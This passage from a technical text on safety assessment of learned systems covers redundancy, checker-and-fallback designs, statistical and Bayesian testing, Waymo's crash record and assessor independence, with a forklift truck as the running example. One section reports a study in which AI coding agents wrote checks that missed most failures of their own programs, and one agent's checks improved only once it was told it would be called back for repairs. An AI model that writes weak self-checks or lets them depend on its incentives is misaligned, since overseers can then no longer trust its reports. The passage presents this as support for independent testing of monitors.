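The effect of a second channel is easiest to calculate for hardware. The single chain of sensor, controller and valve in the background section had a failure rate λ of 0.000002 per hour, a test interval T of one year and a PFD of 0.0088. With a second, identical chain, either one can shut off the flow into the tank. If the chains fail independently, the chance that both are broken t hours after a test is about (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the interval.

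Real chains also share causes of failure, such as a power supply, a corrosive atmosphere or a technician who adjusts both valves wrongly. Engineers describe this with a common-cause factor β. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) defines such a factor as the probability that a failure affects all the working channels once it affects one. With this term included,

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

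For β = 0.1 and λT = 0.0175, the independent-failure term is 0.00008 and the common-cause term is 0.00088, so the PFD is about 0.00096. More than nine tenths of it comes from the common cause. The second chain reduces the PFD by a factor of nine, whereas a fully independent one would reduce it by a factor of 86. A third identical chain would lower the PFD only to about 0.00088. Halving β to 0.05 with two chains, for example by using separate power supplies and different valve designs, would lower it to about 0.00053.

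The formula does not cover a network's misses, because an annual test does not find and repair them. Two cameras side by side that run the same network will also miss nearly all the same people, as if β were close to 1. A scanner and a network work differently enough to have a chance of covering for each other. If the network misses one person in 100 and the scanner one in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss

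0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or one person in 100,000, which is exactly the truck's allowance.

Suppose, however, that in one demand in 10,000 someone steps out from behind a rack too late for either channel to detect them in time. This adds 0.0001 to the chance that both miss, for a total of about 0.00011, or eleven times the allowance. Even if both channels were perfect on all other demands, the total would still be ten times the allowance. Reducing it further requires a change outside the two channels, such as slowing the truck at blind corners or mounting a sensor on the rack.

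Testing the two channels separately would hardly reveal the problem, because the hidden people account for only 1 per cent of the network's misses and 10 per cent of the scanner's. Testers have to run both channels on the same demands and count how often both fail.

### Do different networks and sensors fail together?

The correlation coefficient ρ expresses how strongly two channels' misses coincide. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, show that if each channel misses with a small probability p, then

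chance that both miss ≈ ρp + p²

Two equally good, independent channels could each miss one person in 316 and still meet the truck's target. If ρ were 0.01, the pair would miss four times as many people as the target allows. If ρ were 0.6, they would miss about one person in 530, which is 190 times as many as the target allows and not much better than one channel alone. In the rack example, ρ is only about 0.03.

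Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs. The correlation between the two networks was 0.71 to 0.74 when both learned from the same images, and 0.57 to 0.66 when they learned from different images. Changing the network design hardly changed the correlation. An extra training goal could remove it, but also made the individual networks worse.

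These were small networks on simple tasks, but there is similar evidence for AI that writes software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which combining different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent. It cites another in which more capable models had more strongly correlated errors. In a third study, a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program still reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. This threefold improvement is useful, but the truck's second channel has to provide a factor of 100 or 1,000.

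Different sensors offer more independence than different networks on the same images. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same road scenes and recorded which of 187,544 marked objects each one found. Their results give these miss rates:

| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both would miss if independent | Both miss |
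|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| Pedestrians at all distances | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

The rates are high partly because they include every marked object, even distant ones. Within 10 metres, lidar found 72 per cent of the objects the camera missed, so the second sensor helped. But both missed an object almost twice as often as they would have if their misses were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. If the misses of the truck's network and scanner had the same correlation, both would miss about one person in 2,000, or 50 times the allowance.

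That figure is only an illustration, because the road data count single images instead of demands, and better detectors may have a different correlation. Developers therefore need to measure the correlation on their own truck. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that showing that two channels are independent enough takes about as much data as testing the complete system directly. For the truck, that means a few hundred thousand demands.

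A less demanding approach is to find and remove shared causes of failure. TR 5469 recommends using different sensors, training data, labelling rules and development teams. Different labelling rules matter because two networks will probably both miss people half hidden by a pallet if labellers skipped such people in both sets of images. TR 5469 also suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common-cause failures, but a simulation can only include causes that somebody thought of.

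Some shared causes have nothing to do with learning. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that a software fault can freeze or delay sensor data before the system combines them. Faulty calibration can also shift where objects appear to be, while each sensor still seems healthy. On the truck, a knock to the mast that carries the camera and the scanner could point both at the ceiling.

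### A checker and a fallback

A second channel detects people on its own, whereas a checker evaluates the main channel's output and can hand control to a fallback. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a checker and fallback for self-driving cars. The main channel proposes a movement, and the checker accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the fallback brings the car to a state of minimal risk.

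Let m be the chance that the main channel fails on a demand, c the share of those failures that the checker catches in time, and g the chance that the fallback then fails. The whole function fails if the checker misses the error or the fallback does not work:

PFD = m × ((1 − c) + c × g)

If the truck's network misses one person in 1,000, the checker catches 99 per cent of those misses and the emergency stop fails once in 1,000 times, the PFD is 0.000011. This is slightly above the allowance, so the checker would have to catch slightly more than 99 per cent of the misses. If developers have no evidence for m, the cautious choice is to set it to 1. The checker and fallback then have to meet the whole target by themselves, like the scanner that guards an AI-steered truck.

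Testers must measure c on demands where the main channel fails. If the main channel fails on one demand in 1,000, a checker that accepted everything would be right on the other 999 but would contribute nothing to safety. The value of c also depends on which failures the main channel makes. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) describes a robot that learns to place a cube in a tray while an AI model judges whether it has succeeded. If training eliminates the attempts that leave the cube hovering high above the tray, but not those that leave it just above, the remaining failures are fewer but harder for the judge to recognise. Similarly, if retraining reduces the truck network's misses from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000, but the checker then catches only 95 per cent of them instead of 99, the share of people whom both miss stays at one in 100,000 and the system is no safer.

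*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors into three types, using runway detection from a landing aircraft as its example. The first type checks whether conditions are within the specified limits, as the truck's light meter does, but it will not detect a network failing on a crouching person in good light. The second detects inputs unlike the training data, such as a person carrying a mirror, but a network can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on familiar ones. The third is designed to predict the network's errors from its internal activity or output, for example by checking whether a detected person disappears from one image to the next. That check does not help if the network never detected the person.

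Whoever builds the main channel may also be poorly placed to write its checks. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested this with AI agents that wrote programs for computer games and office-type tasks, along with checks to report when something was wrong. The researchers then changed the environment so that some programs failed. In four of the five kinds of task, the checks written by the agent Codex missed 52 to 89 per cent of the failures. A separate monitor, built from records of normal runs, missed at most 18 per cent in three of those four.

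Builders can sometimes check their own work. When the researchers told Codex that it would be called back for repairs only if a check failed, the misses in one game fell from 69 to 6 per cent. Three other models given the same information still missed 84 per cent or more. These were software tasks with no physical danger, but they show that an assessor should test any checker, whoever wrote it, on real failures of the main channel.

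The fallback needs its own evidence, starting with its timing. On a dry floor the truck has 1.4 metres to spare, so at 2 metres per second the checker has 0.7 seconds to detect that the network has missed someone. A checker that takes a full second to confirm the miss is too late, even if it is always correct.

The fallback also has to leave people safe. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed soldering robot that worked without a fence for just over five hours on a Korean production line. A neural network processes laser measurements of the surroundings. The robot stops if something enters its workspace and slows to 70 per cent of normal speed if something comes close. At the reduced speed, the faster arm's energy was within the study's limits for a worker's hands, arms and chest, but was 2.7 times the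 limit for the face.

Kim and colleagues considered contact with the face unlikely because the arms work between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor, below average head height. But a worker bending down to pick up a dropped part could have their face at that height. Slowing the robot to 43 per cent of its speed would bring the energy within the limit, because energy falls with the square of speed. The researchers call the monitor a research prototype and do not claim it is a certified safety system.

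### The cost of stopping too often

Conservative fallbacks slow production. Kim and colleagues recorded the production of ten motors with workers nearby and replayed the data with different safety rules. Their learned monitor added 9 per cent to the production time, compared with a robot that never slowed or stopped. A conventional rule, which stopped the robot whenever anything came within 0.2 metres of its table, added 23 per cent. The time saved is a strong commercial reason to include a learned part in a safety function. But the comparison measures only lost time, so it does not show that the learned monitor protects people as well as the simpler rule.

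*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes reporting the safety a monitor adds, the hazard that remains and the resulting loss of availability. The remaining hazard is the quantity to compare with the target, because a monitor that prevents 90 per cent of accidents may still leave a truck with far more accidents than the target allows. Availability matters too, since a monitor that prevents every accident by never letting the truck move has no practical use.

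Even a low rate of false alarms can cause many stops. At ten images a second, the truck's checker makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it wrongly rejects one in 10,000, the truck stops needlessly 3.6 times an hour. If a worker takes five minutes to walk over and restart it each time, the truck loses 18 minutes of every hour. In Cao, Deng and Kersting's experiments, the separate monitor that caught most failures also raised alarms in more than half of the cases where the environment had changed but the program still worked.

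Developers can reduce needless stops by requiring two channels to agree before the truck brakes, but the truck then fails to stop whenever either channel misses a person. With the network and scanner from the earlier example, this would happen about once in 91 demands if their misses were independent, which is more often than with either channel alone. An assessor therefore has to check how the software combines the channels as well as how many there are. Requiring any two of three channels to agree is a common compromise.

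Developers also need to know which stops were unnecessary, which is hard to determine. Salako and Muhammad note that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. Someone has to use the data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on assumptions about how other people would have moved.

The Hitachi envelope also intervened in some scenarios that the planner would have completed safely by itself. Fraunhofer IKS considers such caution generally desirable and judged the loss of productivity acceptable. However, a simulation does not show whether people would get annoyed and switch the envelope off. If warehouse staff muted only the truck's checker, and only during 1 per cent of demands, a network that misses one person in 1,000 would use up the truck's entire allowance on those demands alone.

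## How many failure-free demands a claim needs

The most direct way to check the truck is to count how often it had to stop for a person and how often it failed to, without examining its internal design. If it never fails, how many required stops must the record include to support a claim of one missed stop in 100,000?

Suppose the function fails on each demand with probability p, and no outcome affects any other. It then completes n demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the PFD is below p, the tester chooses n so that a function with a PFD of exactly p would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − confidence and solving for n gives

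n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − p)

A function with a PFD higher than p has an even smaller chance of passing. At 95 per cent confidence, n is roughly 3 ÷ p.

| Claimed limit on the PFD | 95% confidence, no failures | 99% confidence, no failures | 95% confidence, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | about 47,400 |
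| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | about 474,000 |

A claim ten times as strict needs ten times as many failure-free demands. Statistical testing could feasibly have checked Sizewell B's limit of one failure in 1,000 demands, shown in the second row.

The last column comes from a test that tolerates one failure. The chance that a function with a PFD of p has either no failures or exactly one must then be at most 5 per cent:

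(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

A second failure would raise the number of demands needed for the truck's claim to about 630,000. Testers have to decide in advance how many failures they will tolerate. If they plan for 299,572 demands and extend the test to 474,000 only because a failure occurred, a function at the limit has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent.

A function also has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. If the truck missed one person in 200,000, half the rate the claim allows, it would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299,572 demands without a failure. If it missed one in a million, the chance would be 74 per cent.

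### Three million operating hours

At one demand every 10 operating hours, the truck would take about 3 million hours to accumulate 299,572 demands. A single truck running day and night would need 342 years, while a fleet of 500 trucks, each working 6,000 hours a year, would need one year. During that year, the trucks would be working among people before anyone had demonstrated the claim. If each truck only just met the hourly limit, the fleet would have about three dangerous failures that year.

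Developers can collect some of this evidence earlier. If testers put a dummy in front of each truck every two minutes, ten test trucks working round the clock could complete the 299,572 demands in about six weeks. But those demands would cover only situations the testers had thought of, in places they had chosen. Developers can also run the network on trucks that people drive, which exposes it to real people in real aisles, but the drivers' caution affects which situations arise, and this doesn't test the brakes. Only trucks already in use can provide a record of real demands on the finished function.

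### What the count takes for granted

The formula assumes that the test demands resemble real ones, that their outcomes are independent, that the system stays the same, and that someone notices every failure. A failure-free record does not show whether these assumptions hold.

Suppose all the truck's failures happen in dim light, which accounts for 10 per cent of real demands but only 1 per cent of test demands. The real PFD could then be one in 10,000, which is ten times the figure the test supports. Testing each condition separately avoids this error.

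Repeating trials under the same conditions can weaken the claim just as much. If the trials come in batches of ten, with the same person walking the same aisle in the same light, all ten may succeed or fail together. If they do, the 299,572 trials provide about as much evidence as 30,000 independent ones, which again support a claim of only one failure in 10,000 demands.

If developers retrain the network halfway through, the new version has met only about 150,000 demands, enough to claim a failure rate of no more than one in 50,000 demands. Whether any of the earlier record still counts depends on what the retraining changed.

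People can also overlook failures. When a truck fails to stop and the person jumps aside, nothing is damaged and the failure may go unrecorded. If staff report only one missed stop in five, a record of 299,572 demands with no reported failures supports a limit of one failure in 20,000 demands. Counting too many demands also weakens the claim a record can support. A log may count everyone who comes within 4 metres as a demand, including people who would have walked clear anyway. If only a third of the entries were real demands, the record supports a limit of about one in 33,000.

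### Claims beyond the reach of testing

For an aircraft function that may fail once in a billion hours, the same formula requires about 3 billion failure-free hours. That is 342,000 years for one copy, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running continuously.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, concluded in the early 1990s in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method could establish such figures. They also examined two possible ways around the problem. Extrapolating from the falling failure rate as developers find and remove faults still required excessive testing. Running several separately written programs together did not solve the problem either, because at such low failure rates no experiment can establish that the programs fail independently.

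Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a clean record predicts. Suppose an assessor starts out regarding every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the weight on each rate is proportional to e^(−λt), and the average chance of surviving another t hours is

t ÷ (t + t) = 1/2

If nothing else is known about a system that has worked for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of working for the next 1,000. A thousand hours is very little evidence for a claim about a billion hours. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

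Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) reproduce the calculation in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal event to give 95 per cent confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing a rate 20 per cent below that of human drivers would take nearly 5 billion miles, during which about 43 fatal events would be expected.

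These results rule out testing as the only evidence for very strict claims, but they don't rule out combining it with other evidence. They also don't apply to a claim of one in 1,000. The truck's claim falls between these two cases, because a large fleet could collect the failure-free record within a year or so, but only after it enters service.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The classical calculation does not use anything an assessor knew before the test. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible values of the PFD. Bayes' theorem multiplies each probability by the chance that a function with that PFD would have produced the observed record, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The revised probabilities are called the posterior.

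A full prior assigns a probability to every range of PFD between 0 and 1, and assessors rarely have evidence for that much detail. Zhao and colleagues warn that people often choose a prior because it looks plausible or makes the mathematics easy. When a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on that choice.

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires an assessor to specify only as much of the prior as she can defend. For example, she might be 80 per cent confident that a function's PFD is at most one in 10,000, with no opinion about how the remaining 20 per cent is spread, and want to be 95 per cent confident that the PFD is at most one in 1,000. Infinitely many priors fit her stated belief, and CBI finds the one that gives the claim the least support.

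In this case it is easy to work out. The 80 per cent must lie somewhere between 0 and 0.0001. A clean record is least likely at 0.0001, so putting all of the 80 per cent there gives the least credit for success. The other 20 per cent would support the claim if it lay between 0.0001 and 0.001, so the worst case puts it above 0.001. It lies only just above, because tests would soon expose a function that was much worse. The worst-case prior therefore consists of two points, and after n failure-free demands

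confidence = 0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

At n = 1,730, the first product is 0.673 and the second is 0.035, so the confidence is 95 per cent. The classical formula requires 2,995 demands for the same claim.

| Prior confidence that the PFD is at most 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | about 1,730 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
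| 10% | 5,710 |

CBI requires more testing than the classical formula when prior confidence is below about 56 per cent. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. An assessor who was 90 per cent confident beforehand that a car was a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a fatal event to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who was only 10 per cent confident would need 476 million, compared with RAND's 275 million.

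The starting belief also limits the claims that testing can support. In this example, no number of failure-free demands will support a claim that the PFD is below one in 10,000, because the assessor has not said how far below that figure it might be.

A failure makes the worst case much worse. If the assessor allows that the PFD might be zero, the whole 80 per cent could lie at zero, and a single failure would rule that value out. She therefore also needs to justify a minimum PFD above zero. With a minimum of one in a million, one failure raises the requirement from about 1,730 demands to about 8,470. The classical test requires about 4,740 after one failure.

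### Two meanings of 95 per cent

Classical, or frequentist, confidence measures how rarely a function at the limit would pass the test, whereas Bayesian confidence describes what the assessor may believe about this particular function after it has passed.

If 80 of 100 functions have a PFD of 0.0001 and the other 20 have a PFD just above 0.001, about 67 of the good ones and 3.5 of the bad ones will pass the 1,730 demands, so 95 per cent of those that pass are good. That share is high because most of the functions were good to begin with, even though the test is fairly weak and 18 per cent of the bad functions pass it.

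Now suppose that 99 of the 100 functions are bad and that each is tested with the full 2,995 demands. About five bad functions pass, and the one good function has about a three in four chance of passing. Most of the functions that pass are therefore bad, even though the test has a classical confidence of 95 per cent. An assessor who reads "95 per cent confidence" in a report needs to know whether it is classical or Bayesian and, if Bayesian, what prior was used.

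A bound also differs from the average PFD that a risk calculation uses. After 1,730 clean demands, the two-point prior gives an average of 0.000145. The worst case for the average instead puts the doubtful 20 per cent at a PFD of about 0.00073, and gives 0.000149. The difference is small here, but Zhao and colleagues show that reusing a worst case calculated for a different question always makes the result too optimistic.

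### Where the 80 per cent might come from

Past projects are the most natural source for an assessor's starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, developed and checked in the same way, proved as reliable as hoped after long use, and then lowering that fraction to allow for doubts about the data. If 20 of 25 comparable functions had proved to fail less than once in 10,000 demands, an assessor might start from 80 per cent or a little less. But showing this for even one function would have taken about 30,000 demands in service, so few industries have such a record.

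Simulation and verification can also contribute. In Salako and Muhammad's account, experts review the test results, the development process and experience with comparable systems, and formal procedures help them turn their judgement into a probability. American nuclear risk assessments have used such procedures, which make the judgement easier to examine but do not guarantee that it is correct. The assessor must leave the test results out of the prior to avoid counting the same successes twice.

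This is harder for learned components because nobody can yet prove their design correct. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest basing the prior confidence mainly on simpler parts that engineers can verify, such as a monitor that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. The truck's laser scanner and speed limiter could be such parts if they protect people in all the specified conditions.

Even with 80 per cent prior confidence that the truck misses at most one person in a million, its claim would still need about 173,000 failure-free demands, or 1.7 million operating hours. That is usefully less than 3 million hours, but an assessor would have to justify 80 per cent confidence in a figure ten times stricter than the target before the truck had met any real demands. Neither the network's test score nor a few thousand track trials could justify that confidence.

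### When more successes lower confidence

CBI in this form still assumes that trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for doubt about that assumption. Its model adds a second unknown, the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. If this equals the PFD, the outcomes are independent, and if it is higher, failures tend to cluster. The assessor states how likely clustering is, and the method again finds the worst case.

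In the first example, the assessor is 75 per cent confident that the PFD is at most one in 100,000 and wants to claim that it is at most one in 10,000. As failure-free tests accumulate, confidence in the claim rises at first but eventually falls.

A long clean record can come from a function whose test outcomes are completely tied together, so that a whole series either succeeds or fails. If such a function has a PFD just above one in 10,000, it has about a 99.99 per cent chance of passing a series of any length. A function with independent outcomes and a PFD of one in 100,000 has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100,000 tests and a 5 per cent chance of passing 300,000. The longer the clean record, the better the first function explains it compared with the second.

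Similar cases can occur in practice when the tests are all easy, when the procedure that generates them never produces an input that causes failure, or when the people or software judging the results miss failures. For example, a million successful stops in a test hall without windows provide no evidence about whether the safety function works in low sun.

A very small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken a claim. After 100,000 failure-free tests, Salako and Zhao's method gives 99 per cent confidence that the PFD is below 0.000047 if the tests are independent. If the assessor thinks there is a 0.35 per cent chance that the tests are positively correlated, the limit rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high. This higher limit is the weakest conclusion consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs, not an estimate of the actual PFD. The stronger conclusion depended almost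 entirely on independence, for which the 100,000 successes provided no evidence.

The decline does not occur if the function might have no faults, since a faultless function can also pass any number of tests. Salako and Zhao apply this to a reactor protection system simple enough that it might be faultless. With 70 per cent prior confidence that the system has no faults, and a 5 per cent chance of positive correlation, confidence in the claim rises towards a ceiling of about 93 per cent. The same argument might apply to the software of a simple speed limiter, but not to a network that detects people.

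A few failures can help in the long run. If one test fails and thousands succeed, the outcomes cannot all be tied together, and confidence can eventually approach certainty. But each failure also means that many more successes are needed, so it is better to reduce the doubt by investigating its causes. Testers can spread trials over many sites and weeks, and can deliberately disable the truck's braking in some trials to see whether the observers record the failure.

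### Logs that do not say what went wrong

Even a complete count of errors can mislead if it doesn't distinguish between types. A checker that monitors a self-driving car can raise a false alarm, which stops the car needlessly, or miss a hazard. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a log of 50,000 decisions with two errors of each kind. If the log recorded only the total, the four errors could all be false alarms or all be missed hazards.

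They then calculate how much the missing detail matters. Their assessor is 90 per cent confident that the chance of an error of either kind is at most 1.09 in 10 billion per decision, and requires 95 per cent confidence in a slightly looser limit. As long as there are no errors, every version of the calculation requires the same number of decisions.

The results differ once the checker makes its first error. Suppose this happens after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the log does not record the type of error, the checker needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to restore 95 per cent confidence. If the log does record the type, and the assessor assumes that each type has a probability of at least one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵), the checker needs about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many. If the assessor instead assumes a minimum only for the total probability of error, no number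 of further correct decisions is enough.

The reason is that a good checker might make nearly all its errors in one way. Suppose the observed error is a missed hazard. In the worst case, nearly all the errors made by the good checkers the assessor had in mind are false alarms, so a missed hazard is strong evidence that this checker is not one of them. If the assessor's beliefs allow good checkers that never miss a hazard, a single miss could rule out all of them. A calculation that pools the two kinds of error cannot account for this.

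An assessor using the pooled log may therefore believe she has taken the most cautious view when a more cautious one exists, because CBI guarantees the worst case only for the evidence and model it is given. When the error types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible split and using the lowest confidence. With two errors, the splits are two false alarms, two missed hazards, or one of each.

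The thousandfold difference comes from an extreme example. The claim is less than 1 per cent looser than the developers' target, so removing even small doubts takes many failure-free demands, and the assumed minimum of 10⁻¹⁵ is far smaller than anything testers could measure. The study's limit also applies to the total chance of error, whereas the truck's limit applies only to people it fails to stop for. A truck maker can easily log false alarms and missed people separately, and should do so from the first day, because it may be impossible to tell them apart later.

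### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has one of the largest public records of a learned system working among people. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
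|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's figures imply only about three crashes in the first row, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo calculates 95 per cent intervals for its crash rates with an exact Poisson method, which treats crashes as rare, independent events. For a count of three, the interval is 0.6 to 8.8, or a reduction of roughly 85 to 99 per cent if the human figure is exact. Crashes that injured pedestrians are the outcome most like the truck's hazard. There were seven of these instead of the expected 93, a reduction of roughly 85 to 97 per cent. Chance alone therefore cannot explain either difference.

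The result also depends on who the cars are compared with. The human benchmark covers everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on surface streets in the same counties, including drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but cannot adjust for the time of day. For crashes with any reported injury, it also raises the human figure to allow for the 32 per cent of such crashes that are not reported to the police. The comparison shows how Waymo's cars perform against current traffic, but the mileage data needed to compare them with sober, attentive drivers are lacking.

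Waymo produces these figures itself but publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Its researchers described the method in a journal article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), when the total was 56.7 million miles.

IIHS, the insurers' research institute that had tested pedestrian braking in the dark, checked Waymo's record independently in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and minor scrapes, then judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own figure. With only 64 crashes, chance alone leaves a range of about 59 to 75 per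 cent for the overall reduction, and the researchers' judgements about which crashes were reportable add further uncertainty.

The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, but the cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag, a trade magazine. Although this is an outside study, it depends on mileage data that Waymo supplies voluntarily. Other operators do not supply theirs, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

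This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they operate. It applies to the whole service, including the remote staff who can help a car in unusual situations. It excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The reduction also varied by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent below the benchmark, while rear-end injury crashes were only 48 per cent below it.

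Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths alone, so it counts them with serious injuries. Human drivers would have had about three fatal events over 271 million miles at the national rate in the RAND calculation. That distance is close to the 275 million miles Kalra and Paddock required, but their figure assumes no fatal events and a car that does not change, whereas Waymo combines the miles of all its software versions. Even if its fleet drove 5 million miles a week, a single version would have to stay in service unchanged for 55 weeks without a fatal event to meet that requirement.

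## Who counts as independent and what independence adds

The IIHS researchers who checked Waymo's crash record did not work for Waymo, but they used mileage data that Waymo supplied. An outside assessor of the warehouse truck may likewise be paid by the developers, watch recordings they chose and apply a test they designed. Functional safety standards focus on the assessor's position relative to the developers, which is only one of the ways an assessor can depend on them.

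### Person, department or organisation

IEC 61508 recognises three degrees of independence, which Sammarco and Fries (2003) define in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, guidance for American mines. An independent person takes no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that do the work. An independent organisation also has its own management and resources. It can be another company, or a division or subsidiary of the developer's company.

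The minimum level of independence depends on the highest SIL among the system's safety functions. The levels below come from IEC (1997), a late draft of the first edition. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page from a control systems maker that sells assessments, describes the same levels for the 2010 edition.

| SIL | Minimum for a familiar, simple design | Minimum for a new or complex design |
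|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent person | Independent person |
| 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| 4 | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

The standard allows a choice of level of independence at SIL 2 and SIL 3. The 1997 draft lists reasons for choosing the stricter level, including lack of experience with similar designs, greater complexity, new technology and little standardisation. Most of these apply to a truck that detects people with a neural network, so its SIL 2 function calls for an independent department. If no industry standard specifies the level, the draft says the choice should be justified in writing.

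Even for SIL 4, a company can use its own staff as the independent organisation if they have the skills and are separate in management and resources, according to IEC guidance reproduced in Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*. A small firm may have to hire an outsider even when only an independent person is required.

Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) explains the rising scale as protection against self-confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one expects in one's own work. It warns that many firms notice a lack of independence only late in a project, when the assessors are already part of the delivery team. Intertek sells independent assessments, so it has a commercial interest in giving this warning, but late discovery is plausible wherever a firm plans only one assessment, at the end of the project.

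Other standards differ in detail. According to Nunns, in *The art of assessing functional safety through the supply chain*, the process-industry standard IEC 61511 is less strict about independence and does not link it to the SIL. In the machinery standard, IEC 62061, IEC has added independence requirements for software verification and for validation. The third edition of IEC 61508 will probably also cover more than assessment, since IEC's 2025 draft has separate tables of minimum independence for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment.

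Carmakers use ISO 26262, which grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Its "confirmation measures" are reviews of key documents, an audit of the development process and an assessment of the safety achieved. The assessment takes the results of the reviews and the audit into account, according to the automotive website 42how. At ASIL B the standard recommends but does not require an assessment by someone other than the author of the work. At ASIL C the assessor must come from a different team, and at ASIL D from a department or organisation with separate management, resources and authority to release the product. The review of the hazard analysis needs this highest degree of independence at every ASIL, because a mistake in that analysis could give the project too low a grade and so too little scrutiny.

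### People, data, method and money

An organisation chart shows whether the assessor reports to the project manager, but not where the test data came from, who decided what counts as a failure, or who can withhold the next contract.

| What is independent | Example for the truck | A risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| People | The assessor does not report to the project manager | The assessor accepts weak evidence to protect the schedule |
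| Data | The assessor films people in a warehouse the developers have never used | Training and test images both lack crouching people |
| Test method | The assessor decides how trials start and what counts as a missed stop | Every trial starts with the person in full view |
| Funding | An insurer or a common fund pays | The assessor fears losing the client |

Evaluators can be independent of a developer and still rely on its data. If the University of Michigan's researchers had reused Epic's labels for sepsis, they would probably have come much closer to Epic's result, however independent they were.

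Independent data and methods matter because developers' blind spots affect both the product and its tests, so the results look consistent. An outside assessor can have the same blind spots. Suppose the developers and the assessor each miss one serious flaw in ten. If they missed flaws independently, both would miss one in 100. With a correlation of 0.6, roughly what Gottschalk and colleagues measured between networks trained on different images, both would miss about 6 in 100. The correlation between human teams may be quite different. But an assessor who uses the developers' simulator, the same public images and the same list of conditions has little chance of finding what the developers missed.

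### What an assessor does

An assessor judges whether the work achieves the required safety. People often confuse this with an audit, in which an auditor checks whether staff followed the agreed procedures. The assessor uses the audit results as part of the evidence.

The 61508 Association describes five stages of assessment for the process industry:

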